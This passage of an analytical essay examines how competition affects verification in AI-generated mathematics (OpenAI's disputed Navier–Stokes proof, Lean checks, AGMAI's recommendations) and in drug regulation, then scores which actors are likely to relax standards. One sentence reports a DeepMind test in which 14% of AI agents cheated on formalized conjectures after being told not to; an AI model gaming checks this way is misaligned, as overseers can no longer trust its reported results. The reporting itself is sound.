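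Buckmaster says he heard on September 3 that OpenAI had learned of the pair's progress and was using the same approach, which almost nobody else was pursuing. OpenAI says it had heard only that prize problems had been solved, and that until the September 6 contact it believed the pair had solved Navier–Stokes itself. Sébastien Bubeck, who leads the company's mathematics research, says its model solved the Euler problem in an entirely different way. But its Navier–Stokes proof followed a method similar to the pair's, according to Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy*. The similarity doesn't show where the idea came from, because Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa's work was public and OpenAI's agents could read a stored copy of the internet.

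The pair had also put all their drafts into Codex. Buckmaster says he twice asked OpenAI whether it had trained the model on those sessions, and it did not answer that question. OpenAI denies that its staff or agents saw the work before its release or looked up specific user data. It says it "cannot rule out" that de-identified data from the pair's use of its products helped improve its models, but thinks this is unlikely. Buckmaster says he is not accusing anyone and has asked for an independent investigation, as Live Science's *'Why would you ruin your career?'* reports.

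The accounts of the September 6 conversations differ more. OpenAI says it offered to publish at the same time and to recognize the pair's priority in a joint announcement. Buckmaster says OpenAI gave him two options, both of which excluded Alpöge as an author because he worked for a competitor. He also says Bubeck made remarks that he took as threats. Bubeck calls the allegations "false and inflammatory". No independent account had emerged when The Next Web's *The mathematicians published machine-checkable proofs* appeared, so neither version can be treated as established.

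Anyone with a computer can test the proof, but only OpenAI holds the training records that might show where its model's ideas came from. *Navier–Stokes, AI and the future of research in mathematics* (2026), an essay by an anonymous Belgian researcher, objects that the manuscript's title page names "OPENAI" as the sole author, which hides who contributed the strategy and what the agents did.

Terence Tao of UCLA, quoted by Live Science, warned that even a rumour can now set off a huge AI effort on a problem, and that mathematicians may stop sharing promising ideas. A structural biologist could once keep rivals away by announcing a crystal, but Buckmaster and Alpöge had the opposite experience. If mathematicians become secretive, their colleagues will no longer catch mistakes in early drafts.

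### Why the machine check survived

The race left the machine check intact but weakened almost everything else. Buckmaster and Alpöge gave up the better write-up. OpenAI's own account doesn't mention any outside review before the announcement like the one it had arranged in May. The two sides were still arguing about credit when they published.

The time each check takes explains much of this. The rule for deciding whether to skip a check depends partly on how much time the delay gives a rival, and 17 hours gives far less than months of refereeing. A false claim to have solved a Millennium Prize problem would also have done serious harm to a company that had already had to withdraw its Erdős claims.

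But two other explanations fit the same facts. One is the order of the work. Buckmaster and Alpöge had finished the Lean proof more than two weeks before they published, so the write-up was the only thing left to cut. A team that polishes its paper first might cut the machine check instead. The pair did resist claiming too much. They believed they had a blowup for an easier variant of Navier–Stokes, but said its Lean verification was incomplete.

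The other explanation is that Lean took the place of outside reviewers. If everyone presumes, as Yuen did, that a Lean proof is correct, there seems to be less reason to delay an announcement until nine experts have reviewed the proof. In that case, OpenAI might have skipped outside review in September even without a rival. We can't separate these causes with only a few episodes from one company.

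OpenAI's next release is a useful test because no rival was known to be close behind. On October 6 it published 722 manuscripts on 372 open problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that 42% came with a complete Lean proof, so most lacked that machine check. Within two days OpenAI had removed three papers over a sign error and revised more than a dozen others, according to Signal Desk's *‘Pure insanity’* (2026). Leech and colleagues point out that repairs are normal in frontier mathematics. However, a complete Lean check does catch a sign error that breaks a proof.

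Speed and competition alone therefore don't predict which checks a lab will keep. It also matters whom a check protects. OpenAI insisted on Lean verification when one error would have embarrassed it worldwide, but published without it when an error would affect only one manuscript among hundreds. Current AI can also quickly search the literature and make a write-up clearer, yet OpenAI left both in need of improvement, and these mostly benefit other mathematicians.

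### What Lean leaves to people

People still have to check that the formal statement matches the intended theorem, and in the Navier–Stokes problem a great deal depends on how "smooth" is defined. Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa had already obtained an Euler blowup with an irregular force. If the formal definition of a smooth force included slightly irregular ones, the formal theorem could be far easier to prove than the prize problem, and Lean would still accept the proof. There is no evidence that this happened, but a reader can rule it out only by comparing the definitions of the force, the fluid's energy and a solution with the official problem.

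Checking that a formal statement matches the original problem can take very little time. One of the October 6 papers proves that the Riemann zeta function, which governs how the prime numbers are spaced, has no zeros in a region where nobody had been able to rule them out. The paper is 199 pages long, but Leech and colleagues note that its formal statement takes nine lines and uses the definition of the zeta function from Lean's standard mathematical library. A number theorist can check those nine lines quickly. For the release as a whole, nobody had confirmed by October 10 that the formal statements matched the original problems.

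The Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence (AGMAI), which the Institute for Advanced Study supports, recommends in *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026) that laboratories make this easier by supplying a separate "challenge file" with each formal proof. The file contains the theorem without its proof, and a program called comparator confirms that the long proof establishes exactly that theorem without extra assumptions. People can then concentrate on the short file. The precaution is sensible because AI agents sometimes cheat. In a DeepMind test cited by The Next Web, 100 agents worked on 71 formalized conjectures, and 14% cheated after being told not to.

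Errors can also spread from one paper to others that rely on it. OpenAI's October 6 solution to a version of Hilbert's tenth problem, about whether any algorithm can determine which equations have solutions in fractions, depends on two other new results from the same release. Anyone relying on it has to know the status of all three. Checking a proof in Lean also doesn't show why the theorem is true, or which of its ideas would help elsewhere. Harvard CMSA's *Report of Summit on Math Research in the Age of AI* (2026), by 32 mathematicians, recommended that formal proof supplement existing practice and that subject experts guide the construction of formal libraries.

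### The Clay Institute's waiting period

The Clay Mathematics Institute builds a delay into its rules for the Millennium prizes. A solution must first appear in a qualifying outlet, normally a refereed journal. The institute will consider awarding the prize only after at least two more years have passed and mathematicians in general have accepted the result. Grigori Perelman posted his proof of the Poincaré conjecture, the one Millennium problem solved earlier, in 2002 and 2003. Several teams then wrote out the argument at book length. In 2010 the institute awarded the prize to Perelman, who declined it.

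A wait like this produces evidence, because people spend it reading, teaching and extending the proof. They can find a misjudged definition or an overlooked earlier paper. The institute also loses nothing by awarding the prize in 2029 instead of 2027.

The rule didn't slow anyone in September, though. OpenAI said it did not intend to claim the prize, and $1 million is small compared with the cost of its computing. It got the attention and credit on the day of the announcement. A waiting period restrains competitors only if it delays a reward they want, such as a job, a grant or permission to sell a product.

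### What OpenAI promised mathematicians

On September 21 OpenAI said that its internal model had solved more than 100 further open problems and that it was seeking advice on how to release them. OpenAI had approached some of the future members of AGMAI, the advisory group, about forming an external board, but they set up an independent group instead. The members take no payment and, AGMAI states, have no power over any company's decisions. Hairer (2026) adds in *Why I agreed to join AGMAI* that they signed nothing that limits what they can say in public, apart from ordinary confidentiality requirements.

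After receiving more than 600 replies to a survey, the group opened its recommendations by asking AI companies to stop testing advanced mathematical problems on private models. For companies that carried on, it asked for:

- a literature search, proper citations and a readable paper for each result
- Lean proofs as far as possible, and a clear statement of what remains unformalized
- the prompts, a summary of the model's reasoning, the time taken and the estimated cost
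- an account of how the company chose the problems and how often the model failed
- money to help people understand the results, distributed by existing nonprofit institutions

OpenAI's October 6 release met some of these requests. The company disclosed that the model had attempted about 4,000 problems, so its reported full or partial results cover roughly 9% of them. It published reasoning summaries for only ten results. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* promised better citations and exposition in future releases, more Lean proofs as the company obtained them, and funding for workshops, conferences and special programmes. It also defended testing internal models on mathematics, saying that this helps the company build tools for scientists.

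On October 15, OpenAI, Anthropic and the Simons Foundation announced $15 million in funding and resources to support mathematicians who evaluate AI-produced research, including $5 million pledged by OpenAI, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Pledges $5 Million for Mathematicians Reviewing AI Research* (2026). The total equals Willison's estimate of what OpenAI's September effort would have cost at public prices. It would come to about $21,000 for each of the 719 manuscripts that remained from the October 6 release. That could pay for a few months of a young mathematician's time per manuscript, but new manuscripts keep arriving.

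The largest change to the release process came on October 26, with OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*. OpenAI described its new manuscripts in mathematics, computer science and physics as "a form of raw research data" that still had to become scientific understanding. It had asked outside experts to act as "shepherds", who would organize groups to study the results and advise on how to release them. The shepherds recommended a different release strategy for each of the three discoveries. Calling the manuscripts raw data is more candid than calling them finished papers, but OpenAI also leaves much of the work of making them understandable to other people. As with the October 6 release, no rival was known to be close behind, so the shepherds have not yet worked under the competitive pressure that may have displaced outside review in September.

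Many critics responded to the October 6 release before the shepherds existed. The Association for Human Mathematics (AHM, 2026) accused OpenAI of ignoring the advisory group's central request, called the release "a demonstration of power" and urged mathematicians to stop working with the company. Marcus (2026) complained in *Brief remark on OpenAI’s giant math drop* that OpenAI had disclosed nothing about the model's design, its training or its failure rate. The count of attempted problems partly addresses the complaint about the failure rate, but the complaints about design and training still stand. The shepherds do not resolve the association's objection, because OpenAI still tests the problems on private models. On October 31, Landymore (2026) reported in *Sam Altman to Infuriated Mathematicians* that OpenAI's chief executive acknowledged the disruption to mathematics but said that the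 work must continue.

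## Judging speed competition between national drug regulators

Patients can't test a drug themselves, so they depend on a national regulator to check it before it goes on sale. Regulators gain no credit for being first, but their governments want to attract research and investment, and companies can choose where to first test a new drug in people. China and Australia let these trials start quickly, and the US government is trying to match them.

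A regulator gives a company permission to test a drug in people and, usually years later, permission to sell it. A mistake about testing endangers a fairly small number of closely monitored volunteers, while a mistake about sale can affect millions of people. Starting trials sooner also produces evidence sooner, whereas weakening the requirements for sale may mean that some evidence is never collected.

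To tell whether a reform removes idle delay or weakens evidence, one can compare the file reviewers had when they decided under the old rules with the one they will have under the new rules. A missing study matters if its results could have changed the decision. Reviewers may also have the same file but less time to read it, and this won't appear in the written rules.

### Faster trial starts in China and Australia

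Until 2015, companies in China often waited more than a year for permission to start a trial, and the regulator had no deadline for answering. The National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology, a US government commission that wants faster American reform, describes the changes in *The Future of U.S.–China Biotechnology Competition* (2025). China's State Council began clearing the backlog in 2015. In 2017 China joined the international body that harmonizes drug-testing standards, and in 2018 it introduced "implied approval", under which a company may start a trial unless the regulator objects within a fixed period.

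That period is 60 working days, and reviews came to average about 50. In September 2025 China added a 30-working-day channel for selected drugs, including some for children and rare diseases and some that companies are developing in several countries at once. China's regulator, the National Medical Products Administration (NMPA), explains in its *Interpretation of the "Announcement on Optimizing the Review and Approval"* that the technical standards stay the same. The doctor leading the trial should review the plan before the company applies, and the company must commit to enrolling its first Chinese participant within 12 weeks.

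A regulator can clear a backlog, or set a deadline that leaves reviewers enough time, without losing evidence. The 30-day channel is harder to judge. The NMPA says that it is reallocating existing reviewers and that applications in the 60-day channel will not slow down. Earlier consultation with doctors and ethics committees could save some of the time. But a regulator that promises to halve its review time with the same staff and standards should be able to show how it saves that time.

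China omits a check in some early trials by letting hospital researchers test cell and gene therapies without meeting all the rules for company-sponsored trials. The US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), which wants to match China's speed, acknowledges in *Operation Trialblazer* (2026) that this involves "tradeoffs around oversight and quality control". Trial participants bear the added risk. Later patients lose protection only if a regulator in China or abroad accepts the results in place of better evidence.

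Under Australia's Clinical Trial Notification scheme, a company notifies the national regulator, which leaves review of the trial plan and safety data to an ethics committee. HHS reports that permission can take as little as 21 to 28 days and that trials begin within 70 days of a final plan. Whether the committee's review is weaker than a regulator's depends on its members' expertise. A committee with a good toxicologist may catch a dangerous starting dose as reliably as a government reviewer, but one without a toxicologist probably won't.

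The growth in Chinese trials is weaker evidence for these policies than it looks. China registered more than 7,100 clinical trials in 2024, compared with about 6,000 in the United States. The commission reports that multinational companies ran only 14.3% of the trials in China that year, so most of the activity came from Chinese companies. Lower costs also attract trials. The figures don't show how many trials would have taken place in the United States if China had kept its slower rules.

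### Where the time goes in the United States

HHS announced Operation TrialBlazer on June 22, 2026, to keep early drug research in the United States. In its roadmap, HHS notes that in 2021 China overtook the United States in share of Phase 1 trials, the first tests in people. The roadmap also shows that little of the American delay comes from formal review.

Before testing a new drug in people, a company files an investigational new drug application with the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The application takes effect after 30 days unless the agency objects. China's fastest channel is formally slower, at 30 working days, or about six weeks. But companies file with the FDA an average of 380 days after requesting a meeting with the agency, and that interval varies by almost 700 days. Ethics review and contracts with hospitals can then add as much as 13 months.

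On these figures, the FDA's review takes about 7% of the average time from the meeting request to permission to start. If ethics review and contracts take the full 13 months, the share falls to about 4%. Abolishing the review would save a month and remove the government's only check on whether the first human dose is safe.

Companies spend much of the 380 days making the drug and testing it in the laboratory and in animals. HHS blames part of the delay on its own unclear rules, which lead companies to collect more data than a first trial needs. Some submit more than six months of data on the drug's stability in storage, although the FDA asks only for enough to cover the length of the trial. HHS believes clearer requirements could save 6 to 12 months. It gives no breakdown of the 380 days to support that estimate, but clarifying an existing rule does not reduce the evidence the FDA asks for.

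Several other proposals have the same advantage. When a trial has dozens of sites, each site's ethics board may review the same document. The FDA is considering a rule that would require a single board to review it for every site. The agency also plans an online tracker to show companies when reviewers have finished with a change to a trial's plan. Companies often wait for an answer even when the rules let them proceed without one.

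The FDA launched a related pilot on September 15 (Wu, 2026, *FDA launches pilot program to speed up early US drug research*). Outside research institutions will help companies prepare their applications, and the FDA will review each part as soon as it is ready. Companies had until October 30 to apply, according to the FDA. In *FDA moving fast on expedited IND pilot* (2026), BioCentury expected the first drug applications under the pilot in 2027, so nobody can judge the results yet. Reviewing parts as they arrive removes waiting, but somebody still needs to examine the finished application as a whole, because a dose that looks safe in the animal data may not be safe for the patients in the trial plan.

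In a comment to the FDA, *Expedited Investigational New Drug (IND) Pilot Program*, the National Center for Health Research objects that the agency has not shown that its review period is a major cause of delay. The roadmap's figures support this objection, but they also support the parts of the pilot that deal with preparation and ethics review, which take most of the time.

At least one proposal concerns fees rather than speed. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Proposes Expedited Investigational New Drug Pilot Program* (2026), a law firm's briefing, reports discussions about charging companies higher fees for applications without data from US trials. A fee based on location would not distinguish a careful foreign trial from a careless one, although enrolling American patients makes a trial more relevant to American medicine.

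| Reform | What it removes | Delay or evidence? |
|---|---|---|
| China clears its backlog (2015) | Time in a queue | Idle delay |
| China's implied approval (2018) | Open-ended waiting | Idle delay, if 60 working days are enough |
| China's 30-working-day channel (2025) | Half the review period for selected drugs | Unclear without knowing how the same staff save the time |
| China's researcher-led trials | Some checks before early trials | Evidence about participants' safety |
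| Australia's notification scheme | The regulator's own review | Replaces one check with another |
| Clearer US rules for first trials | Data that the FDA never required | Mostly idle delay |
| A single US ethics board for each trial (proposed) | Repeat reviews of one document | Mostly idle delay, though a second board may catch something |
| One US pivotal trial instead of two (2026) | A second controlled trial | Evidence, unless something equally convincing replaces it |

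### The move to one pivotal trial

The last reform in the table concerns permission to sell drugs. The FDA historically relied on two pivotal trials, although a 1997 law let it accept one together with "confirmatory evidence". In February 2026 Martin Makary, then FDA commissioner, and Vinay Prasad, then head of the FDA centre that regulates vaccines and gene therapies, announced that one trial would become the default. *One Pivotal Trial, the New Default Option for FDA Approval* (Prasad and Makary, 2026) lists the kinds of confirmatory evidence that could support the single trial, including knowledge of how the drug works, animal studies, results in a related disease, and data on similar drugs.

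The FDA was already approving many drugs on the basis of one trial before it announced this as the default. BioSpace's *FDA’s One Trial Policy Not a Revolution but a Potentially Risky Evolution* cites AgencyIQ's count that 66% of the new drugs approved by the FDA's main drug centre in 2024 relied on one trial. Most cancer drugs already did. The new default therefore matters mainly for the remaining third, which includes drugs for common conditions.

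Makary resigned in May after 13 months as FDA commissioner (Drug Topics, *Makary Resigns as FDA Commissioner After 13 Months Via Screenshot*, 2026), and Kyle Diamantas became acting commissioner. In July, Representative Diana DeGette complained that Makary had announced major policies in journal articles and podcasts, so researchers did not know what was official (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). RAPS's *Diamantas backtracks on Makary’s policies issued in journal articles* describes Diamantas's retreat from that practice.

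The one-trial policy survived because the FDA had by then put it into a draft guidance, published in June under Diamantas. The draft, FDA's *Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness for Human Drug and Biological Products* (2026), is more demanding than the article. If a company lacks strong confirmatory evidence, its single trial must be "highly persuasive". That would typically mean measuring an outcome such as death or irreversible illness, enrolling a broad range of patients at several sites, and showing consistent results. Even so, Arnold & Porter thinks the draft may shift the burden onto the FDA to justify asking for a second trial (*FDA Issues Revised Draft Guidance on Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness*, 2026).

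In late November the guidance was still a draft, which the FDA marks as "not for implementation". Diamantas's resignation took effect on December 4 (Bascom and Cooper, 2026, *HHS names new acting FDA commissioner*). Sara Brenner is replacing him, also as acting commissioner, after the White House withdrew a nominee for the permanent post (Gardner, 2026, *Sara Brenner again tapped to lead FDA as ‘acting’ commissioner*). Brenner's FDA can finish the guidance, rewrite it or leave it alone, but the 1997 law still allows approvals based on one trial in any of these cases.

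Competition with China explains less of this change than it does of the trial-start reforms. Prasad and Makary justified the change by citing the cost of trials and advances in biology, and did not mention foreign regulators. HHS later presented the draft guidance as part of TrialBlazer. A company that moves its first trial to Shanghai or Sydney still needs the FDA's approval to sell in the United States, so the FDA can keep a demanding approval standard without driving those companies away from the US market.

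### What a second trial adds

An inert drug can look better than a placebo in a trial by luck alone. At the usual statistical threshold, this happens 2.5% of the time, or 250 times in 10,000. If two independent trials both have to succeed, the chance falls to 0.025 × 0.025, or about 6 in 10,000. Prasad and Makary give both figures in their article.

The share of approvals that are wrong also depends on how many candidates work in the first place. The formula for journals, given earlier, needs one change, because trials sometimes miss a drug that works. Let *w* be the share of candidates that don't work, *m* the chance that one of these passes, and *g* the chance that a working drug passes. The share of wrong approvals is then

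*wm* / (*wm* + *g*(1 − *w*)).

If a regulator requires one trial at 90% power, a drug that doesn't work has a 0.025 chance of approval (*m*) and a drug that works has a 0.9 chance (*g*). Requiring two such trials lowers *m* to 0.000625 and *g* to 0.81. If 100 of every 1,000 candidates work, a regulator that requires one trial approves 90 of these and about 22 of the 900 that don't work, so 20% of its approvals are wrong. A regulator that requires two trials approves 81 that work and, on average, fewer than one that doesn't.

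| Candidates that work | Wrong approvals, one trial | Wrong approvals, two trials | Ineffective drugs the second trial keeps out, per 1,000 candidates | Effective drugs it keeps out, per 1,000 candidates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 73% | 7% | 24 | 1 |
| 10% | 20% | 0.7% | 22 | 9 |
| 50% | 2.7% | 0.1% | 12 | 45 |

A second trial is most useful when few candidate drugs work. When half of them work, it excludes almost four effective drugs for every ineffective one.

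The results for two trials are a best case, because trials with the same flawed design can both be wrong for the same reason. The draft guidance makes the same point and says two different trials may be more persuasive than two identical ones. A company could match the statistical protection of two trials by running one trial with nearly twice as many patients and a much stricter threshold. That would limit errors due to luck, but any flaw in the design would affect the whole result.

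### Confirmatory evidence and AI-designed drugs

The table leaves out confirmatory evidence, which would lower the figures for one trial. A successful trial is 36 times as likely for a working drug as for an inert one (0.9 divided by 0.025), so other evidence would have to be equally strong to replace the second trial completely. If 10% of candidates work, even evidence only five times as likely for a working drug as for an inert one would cut the share of wrong approvals from 20% to about 5%.

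Reviewers have to avoid counting the same evidence twice, though. A company's early studies are often why a candidate is given a 10% chance of working instead of 1%. The draft guidance says that the early results that justified a highly persuasive trial may also serve as its confirmatory evidence. But in this calculation those results have already raised the starting odds to 10%, so they can't also reduce the 20%. Only a stronger trial or new information can do that. The draft acknowledges part of the problem, warning that the usual 2.5% threshold may not prevent enough false positives when the starting odds are low.

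Few AI-designed drugs have completed pivotal trials, so nobody has a reliable estimate of their starting odds. AI could raise the odds by finding molecules that fit their targets better and by rejecting toxic ones early. But a well-designed molecule will still fail if its target has little to do with the disease. The draft guidance treats poorly understood biology as a reason to assume low odds. This may apply to drug candidates whose targets an AI system picked from patterns in patient data, if nobody can explain how the target is connected to the disease.

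Cheaper approval could also lower the odds that a candidate works. Prasad and Makary estimate that a pivotal trial costs $30 million to $150 million, and they expect a surge in drug development now that companies need only one. Companies will probably test some drugs whose chance of working they previously thought too low to justify the cost. If the share of candidates that work fell from 10% to 5%, the share of approvals that are wrong after one trial would rise from 20% to about 35%. If AI brought ten times as many candidates to pivotal trials at unchanged odds, that share would stay the same, but patients would face ten times as many ineffective drugs.

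A reviewer can judge a developer's AI method by its record. The developer can report how many drug candidates it chose with that method, including those it abandoned, and how many succeeded in mid-stage trials. A long record of success would justify assuming that a new candidate has better odds of working. Without such a record, a company's speed in finding a molecule is no reason to ask for less evidence that it works.

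### Prasad and Makary's defence and their critics

Prasad and Makary deny that they are relaxing the FDA's standards. They argue that the two-trial rule suited a time when scientists knew little about how drugs worked, and that researchers can now follow a drug's effects from its molecular target to the patient. Their example is imatinib, a leukaemia drug that the FDA approved in 2001 based on blood counts. National cancer statistics later showed a sharp fall in deaths.

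A strong biological rationale is a good reason to assume a drug is more likely to work, and when half of candidates work, relying on one trial leads to few mistakes. But a drug as effective as imatinib would almost certainly have passed a second trial. Second trials matter most for drugs with modest effects, because luck can more easily make an inert drug look modestly effective than highly effective.

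Prasad and Makary also argue that even four badly designed trials can all mislead, and that reviewers will examine a single trial more carefully. Repeating a bad trial does prove little, but the FDA can insist on a better design whether it requires one trial or two, so this doesn't justify giving up the second. Reviewers might plausibly pay closer attention to a single trial, but the FDA would have to show that they spend the time they save on it. Prasad and Makary say the agency may still require two trials if a drug's mechanism is vague, if the trial has a serious limitation, or if it measures a short-term or indirect sign of benefit.

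Some critics expect the new default to change little. Steven Grossman, a regulatory consultant quoted by BioSpace, thinks the FDA will probably still want two trials for common diseases. But he also sees a large shift in bargaining power, because the FDA will now have to argue for a second trial instead of companies having to argue against it.

Harpreet Singh, a former FDA cancer official, worries that even one large trial may not reveal all the benefits and risks of drugs for conditions such as diabetes. For example, if a side effect occurs in one patient in 1,000, a trial that gives the drug to 1,000 people has a 63% chance of including at least one case. Two such trials together have an 86% chance. Confirmatory evidence about how a drug works does not replace the extra patients, because it mostly concerns benefits rather than unexpected harms.

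Singh also told BioSpace that companies want predictable rules, and would advise a company that has agreed with the FDA on two trials to run both if it can afford them. According to DeGette's statement, the agency reversed itself on a gene therapy for Huntington's disease and demanded a new trial. An unpredictable regulator can cause delay even while promising speed, because companies collect extra data in case its requirements change. In October the FDA published a new framework for rare-disease drugs. *FDA ‘reset’ continues with new plan for reviewing rare disease drugs* (Jensen, 2026) quotes an analyst who thinks the framework might leave investors with less of a "guessing game".

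### The argument that delay costs lives

People who die while a regulator requires more evidence for a drug that works are victims of that requirement, even though they usually can't be identified. AIDS activists pressed this argument on the FDA in the late 1980s, and in 1992 the agency introduced accelerated approval, which lets some drugs reach patients based on early signs of benefit. The draft guidance accepts a version of the argument. After a well-run trial shows a large drop in deaths, a second trial would generally raise serious ethical concerns because it could require doctors to withhold a treatment that probably saves lives.

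We can use the earlier table to estimate when this argument outweighs the case for a second trial. Suppose a second trial adds two years, and an effective drug would otherwise be useful for 12 years before something better replaced it. Each effective drug that passes both trials then loses a sixth of its benefit. These assumptions are invented, but they show what the decision depends on.

If 10% of candidates work, delaying 81 effective drugs does as much harm as losing 13.5 of them entirely. The second trial also rejects nine effective drugs by chance, bringing the total loss to the equivalent of 22.5 effective drugs, but it keeps out about 22 ineffective ones. The second trial is therefore worth requiring only if an ineffective approval does about as much harm as an effective drug does good. The harm would need to be only a tenth as large as the good if 1% of candidates work, but about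 nine times as large if half of them do.

Much of the harm from an ineffective drug comes from patients taking it instead of something better. For a fatal disease with no treatment, that harm may be small, and the case for approving a drug after one good trial is strong. For high blood pressure, where cheap and effective drugs already exist, patients could lose a lot by switching to one that doesn't work. Waiting for more evidence also does less harm there, because those patients already have a treatment.

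The two-year figure may overstate the delay. Companies can run both trials at once, so the second may add cost but little time. Assuming no delay and that 10% of candidates work, a second trial is worth requiring if approving an ineffective drug does about 40% as much harm as approving an effective one does good. A second trial is also much harder to run after approval, because patients who can get the drug from their doctor have little reason to risk receiving a placebo.

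Anyone who believes that patients die because of delays has an even better reason to start with the contract negotiations and repeated ethics reviews that can hold up American trials for as long as 13 months. Shortening these steps would bring effective drugs to market sooner without letting in any more ineffective ones.

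## Predicting who will relax standards first

The FDA can keep a demanding approval standard because no company can sell a new drug in the United States without meeting it. Most institutions that check findings have less power over the people they check. When one of them accepts less evidence, the others start to lose papers, trials or investment. An editor or legislator who wants to defend a requirement should therefore try to predict who will relax standards first.

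### Five questions about each actor

A rough prediction needs five answers, each rated from 0 to 2. Higher numbers mean that the actor has more reason to relax.

| Question | 0 | 1 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| How much does the actor gain from speed? | Almost nothing | Some prestige or money | Its income or survival depends on speed |
| Who bears the harm of an error? | Mostly the actor | The actor and others | Mostly others |
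| How soon do errors show? | Within weeks | Within a few years | After many years, or never |
| Who can punish the actor? | Somebody who does so reliably | Somebody who does so slowly or seldom | Nobody |
| How easily can it take its work to a laxer venue? | It can't avoid the check | It can move some of its work | It can move freely or set its own rules |

These answers stand in for the quantities in the rule about releasing a result unchecked. The gain from speed represents what the actor would lose by waiting, and the other four answers indicate how little of the penalty for an error will reach the actor. The score is the first rating multiplied by the sum of the other four, because an actor with nothing to gain has no reason to relax a standard, however safe it would be to do so. Scores range from 0 to 16. An established drug developer, for example, scores 2 × (1 + 1 + 0 + 1) = 6.

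| Actor | Gains from speed | Others bear the harm | Errors show late | Punishment is weak | Can avoid the check | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jurisdictions that sell permissive rules | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 14 |
| Start-ups | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 12 |
| Journals paid by authors | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 12 |
| AI laboratories | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 10 |
| Militaries in peacetime | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 7 |
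| Established drug developers | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 6 |
| Universities | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 6 |
| Large national regulators | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 5 |
| Conferences and preprint servers | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 4 |

The ratings are judgements based on uneven evidence. Changing any one of the last four answers by a point can reorder the top four actors, but it can't move one of them below any of the other five. Changing the rating for gain from speed can move a top-four actor below one of the other five. A military at war probably rates 2 on that question, which doubles its score to 14.

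### Jurisdictions that sell permissive rules

Some places attract medical companies by requiring less evidence than their neighbours. In 2023 Montana let patients who are not terminally ill buy drugs that have completed only Phase 1 trials. In 2025 it created a licence for clinics that offer those drugs. A 2018 federal law had allowed similar access, but only for people with life-threatening conditions.

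Phase 1 trials usually enrol a few dozen people and mainly test safety and dose. An analysis of trials from 2011 to 2020 by BIO, the biotechnology industry's trade association, and its partners implies that about 15% of drugs entering Phase 2 won approval. Most drugs that qualify under the Montana law will therefore probably never be approved, although companies abandon some for commercial reasons.

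Próspera, a privately run zone on the Honduran island of Roatán, goes further by letting companies choose a foreign country's regulations from a list or propose their own. Minicircle, an American start-up, used the zone to give people an experimental gene therapy intended to increase muscle and slow ageing, charging about $25,000.

The case for allowing drugs to be sold after Phase 1 is strongest for patients who will die before the trials finish. An adult with no other treatment may reasonably accept a poor chance. But consent depends on knowing the odds, and nobody knows them after Phase 1. Selling the drug also doesn't produce much of the missing evidence, because patients who have paid for a treatment won't agree to a placebo and are hard to track once they fly home.

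Permissive places score 14 because their business depends on being laxer than the alternatives and most of their customers come from elsewhere. National governments and drug manufacturers still restrain them somewhat. Honduras repealed the law behind Próspera in 2022, and its Supreme Court ruled such zones unconstitutional in 2024. Próspera's developer responded with an arbitration claim of nearly $11 billion, which shows how expensive it can be for a government to act late. In Montana, patients can get a drug only if its manufacturer is willing to supply it, and a manufacturer that hopes for FDA approval may not want a patient to die outside a controlled trial. Few companies supplied drugs under the 2018 federal law.

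### Start-ups and journals paid by authors

A start-up that runs out of money before it has a result usually closes, so a delay can end the company. It also has little past business to protect. Theranos began selling blood tests through pharmacies in 2013, using a legal category of test that the FDA generally did not review. In 2016 it voided two years of results from its own machines. In 2022 a jury convicted its founder, Elizabeth Holmes, of defrauding investors but acquitted her on the charges concerning patients. One fraud is little evidence of how often start-ups skip checks, but it shows how they can avoid a check legally, and that the people with the power to punish them may not be the people they harmed.

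A journal that charges authors for each accepted paper loses the fee whenever it rejects one. For *Who's Afraid of Peer Review?* (2013), John Bohannon sent versions of a fake, obviously flawed cancer paper to 304 such journals. By the time his article appeared, 157 had accepted the paper and 98 had rejected it. He didn't test journals that charge readers, so the experiment can't show that the fee caused the acceptances. Some fee-charging journals, including *PLOS ONE*, rejected the paper after careful review.

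These publishers do get punished, but slowly. Wiley bought Hindawi, a publisher of such journals, in 2021. In 2023 Hindawi retracted more than 8,000 papers, many from special issues that organised sellers of fake research had exploited, and a major citation index dropped 19 Hindawi journals. Wiley then stopped using the Hindawi name. By then the journals had already collected the fees, and other researchers had cited the papers.

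### Anthropic's molecular biology announcement

AI laboratories gain a great deal from announcing discoveries. Anthropic, for instance, launched a research product in June (*Claude Science, an AI workbench for scientists, is now available*, 2026), and a discovery made by Claude advertises it. Laboratories can also publish results on their own websites without going through an editor.

On September 23, 2026, about two weeks after OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes proof, Anthropic revealed the first result from its own biology laboratory. Anthropic wrote in *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) that Claude had made the find "with only high-level direction from our scientists". The comparison to CRISPR drew attention because biologists had turned that bacterial defence system into a gene-editing tool.

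The agents searched 1.9 billion clusters of related proteins for unusual reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. Constantin (2026), in *Claude found a CRISPR-like enzyme system, and its job is still unknown*, reports that the search took 21.5 hours and 949 agent sessions. For each task, one agent did the work and a second reviewed it. While reading the DNA beside one enzyme in a virus that infects bacteria, an agent noticed evenly spaced repeats. It counted them, compared them with known systems and searched the literature. Its report was one of 19 the agents filed for people to read.

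Before the announcement, Anthropic's scientists had shown in laboratory tests that cells copy the repeats into distinct short RNAs. In published data from one virus, these RNAs made up as much as 8% of the virus's RNA 15 minutes after infection, so the repeats probably do something. The scientists had not shown that the enzyme is active, that it acts on these RNAs, or what the system does for the virus. Feng Zhang, a CRISPR pioneer at MIT and the Broad Institute, had read the manuscript and called the finding "genuinely intriguing", but no journal had reviewed the work. The technical report, *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays* by Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues, has six authors, who all work at Anthropic.

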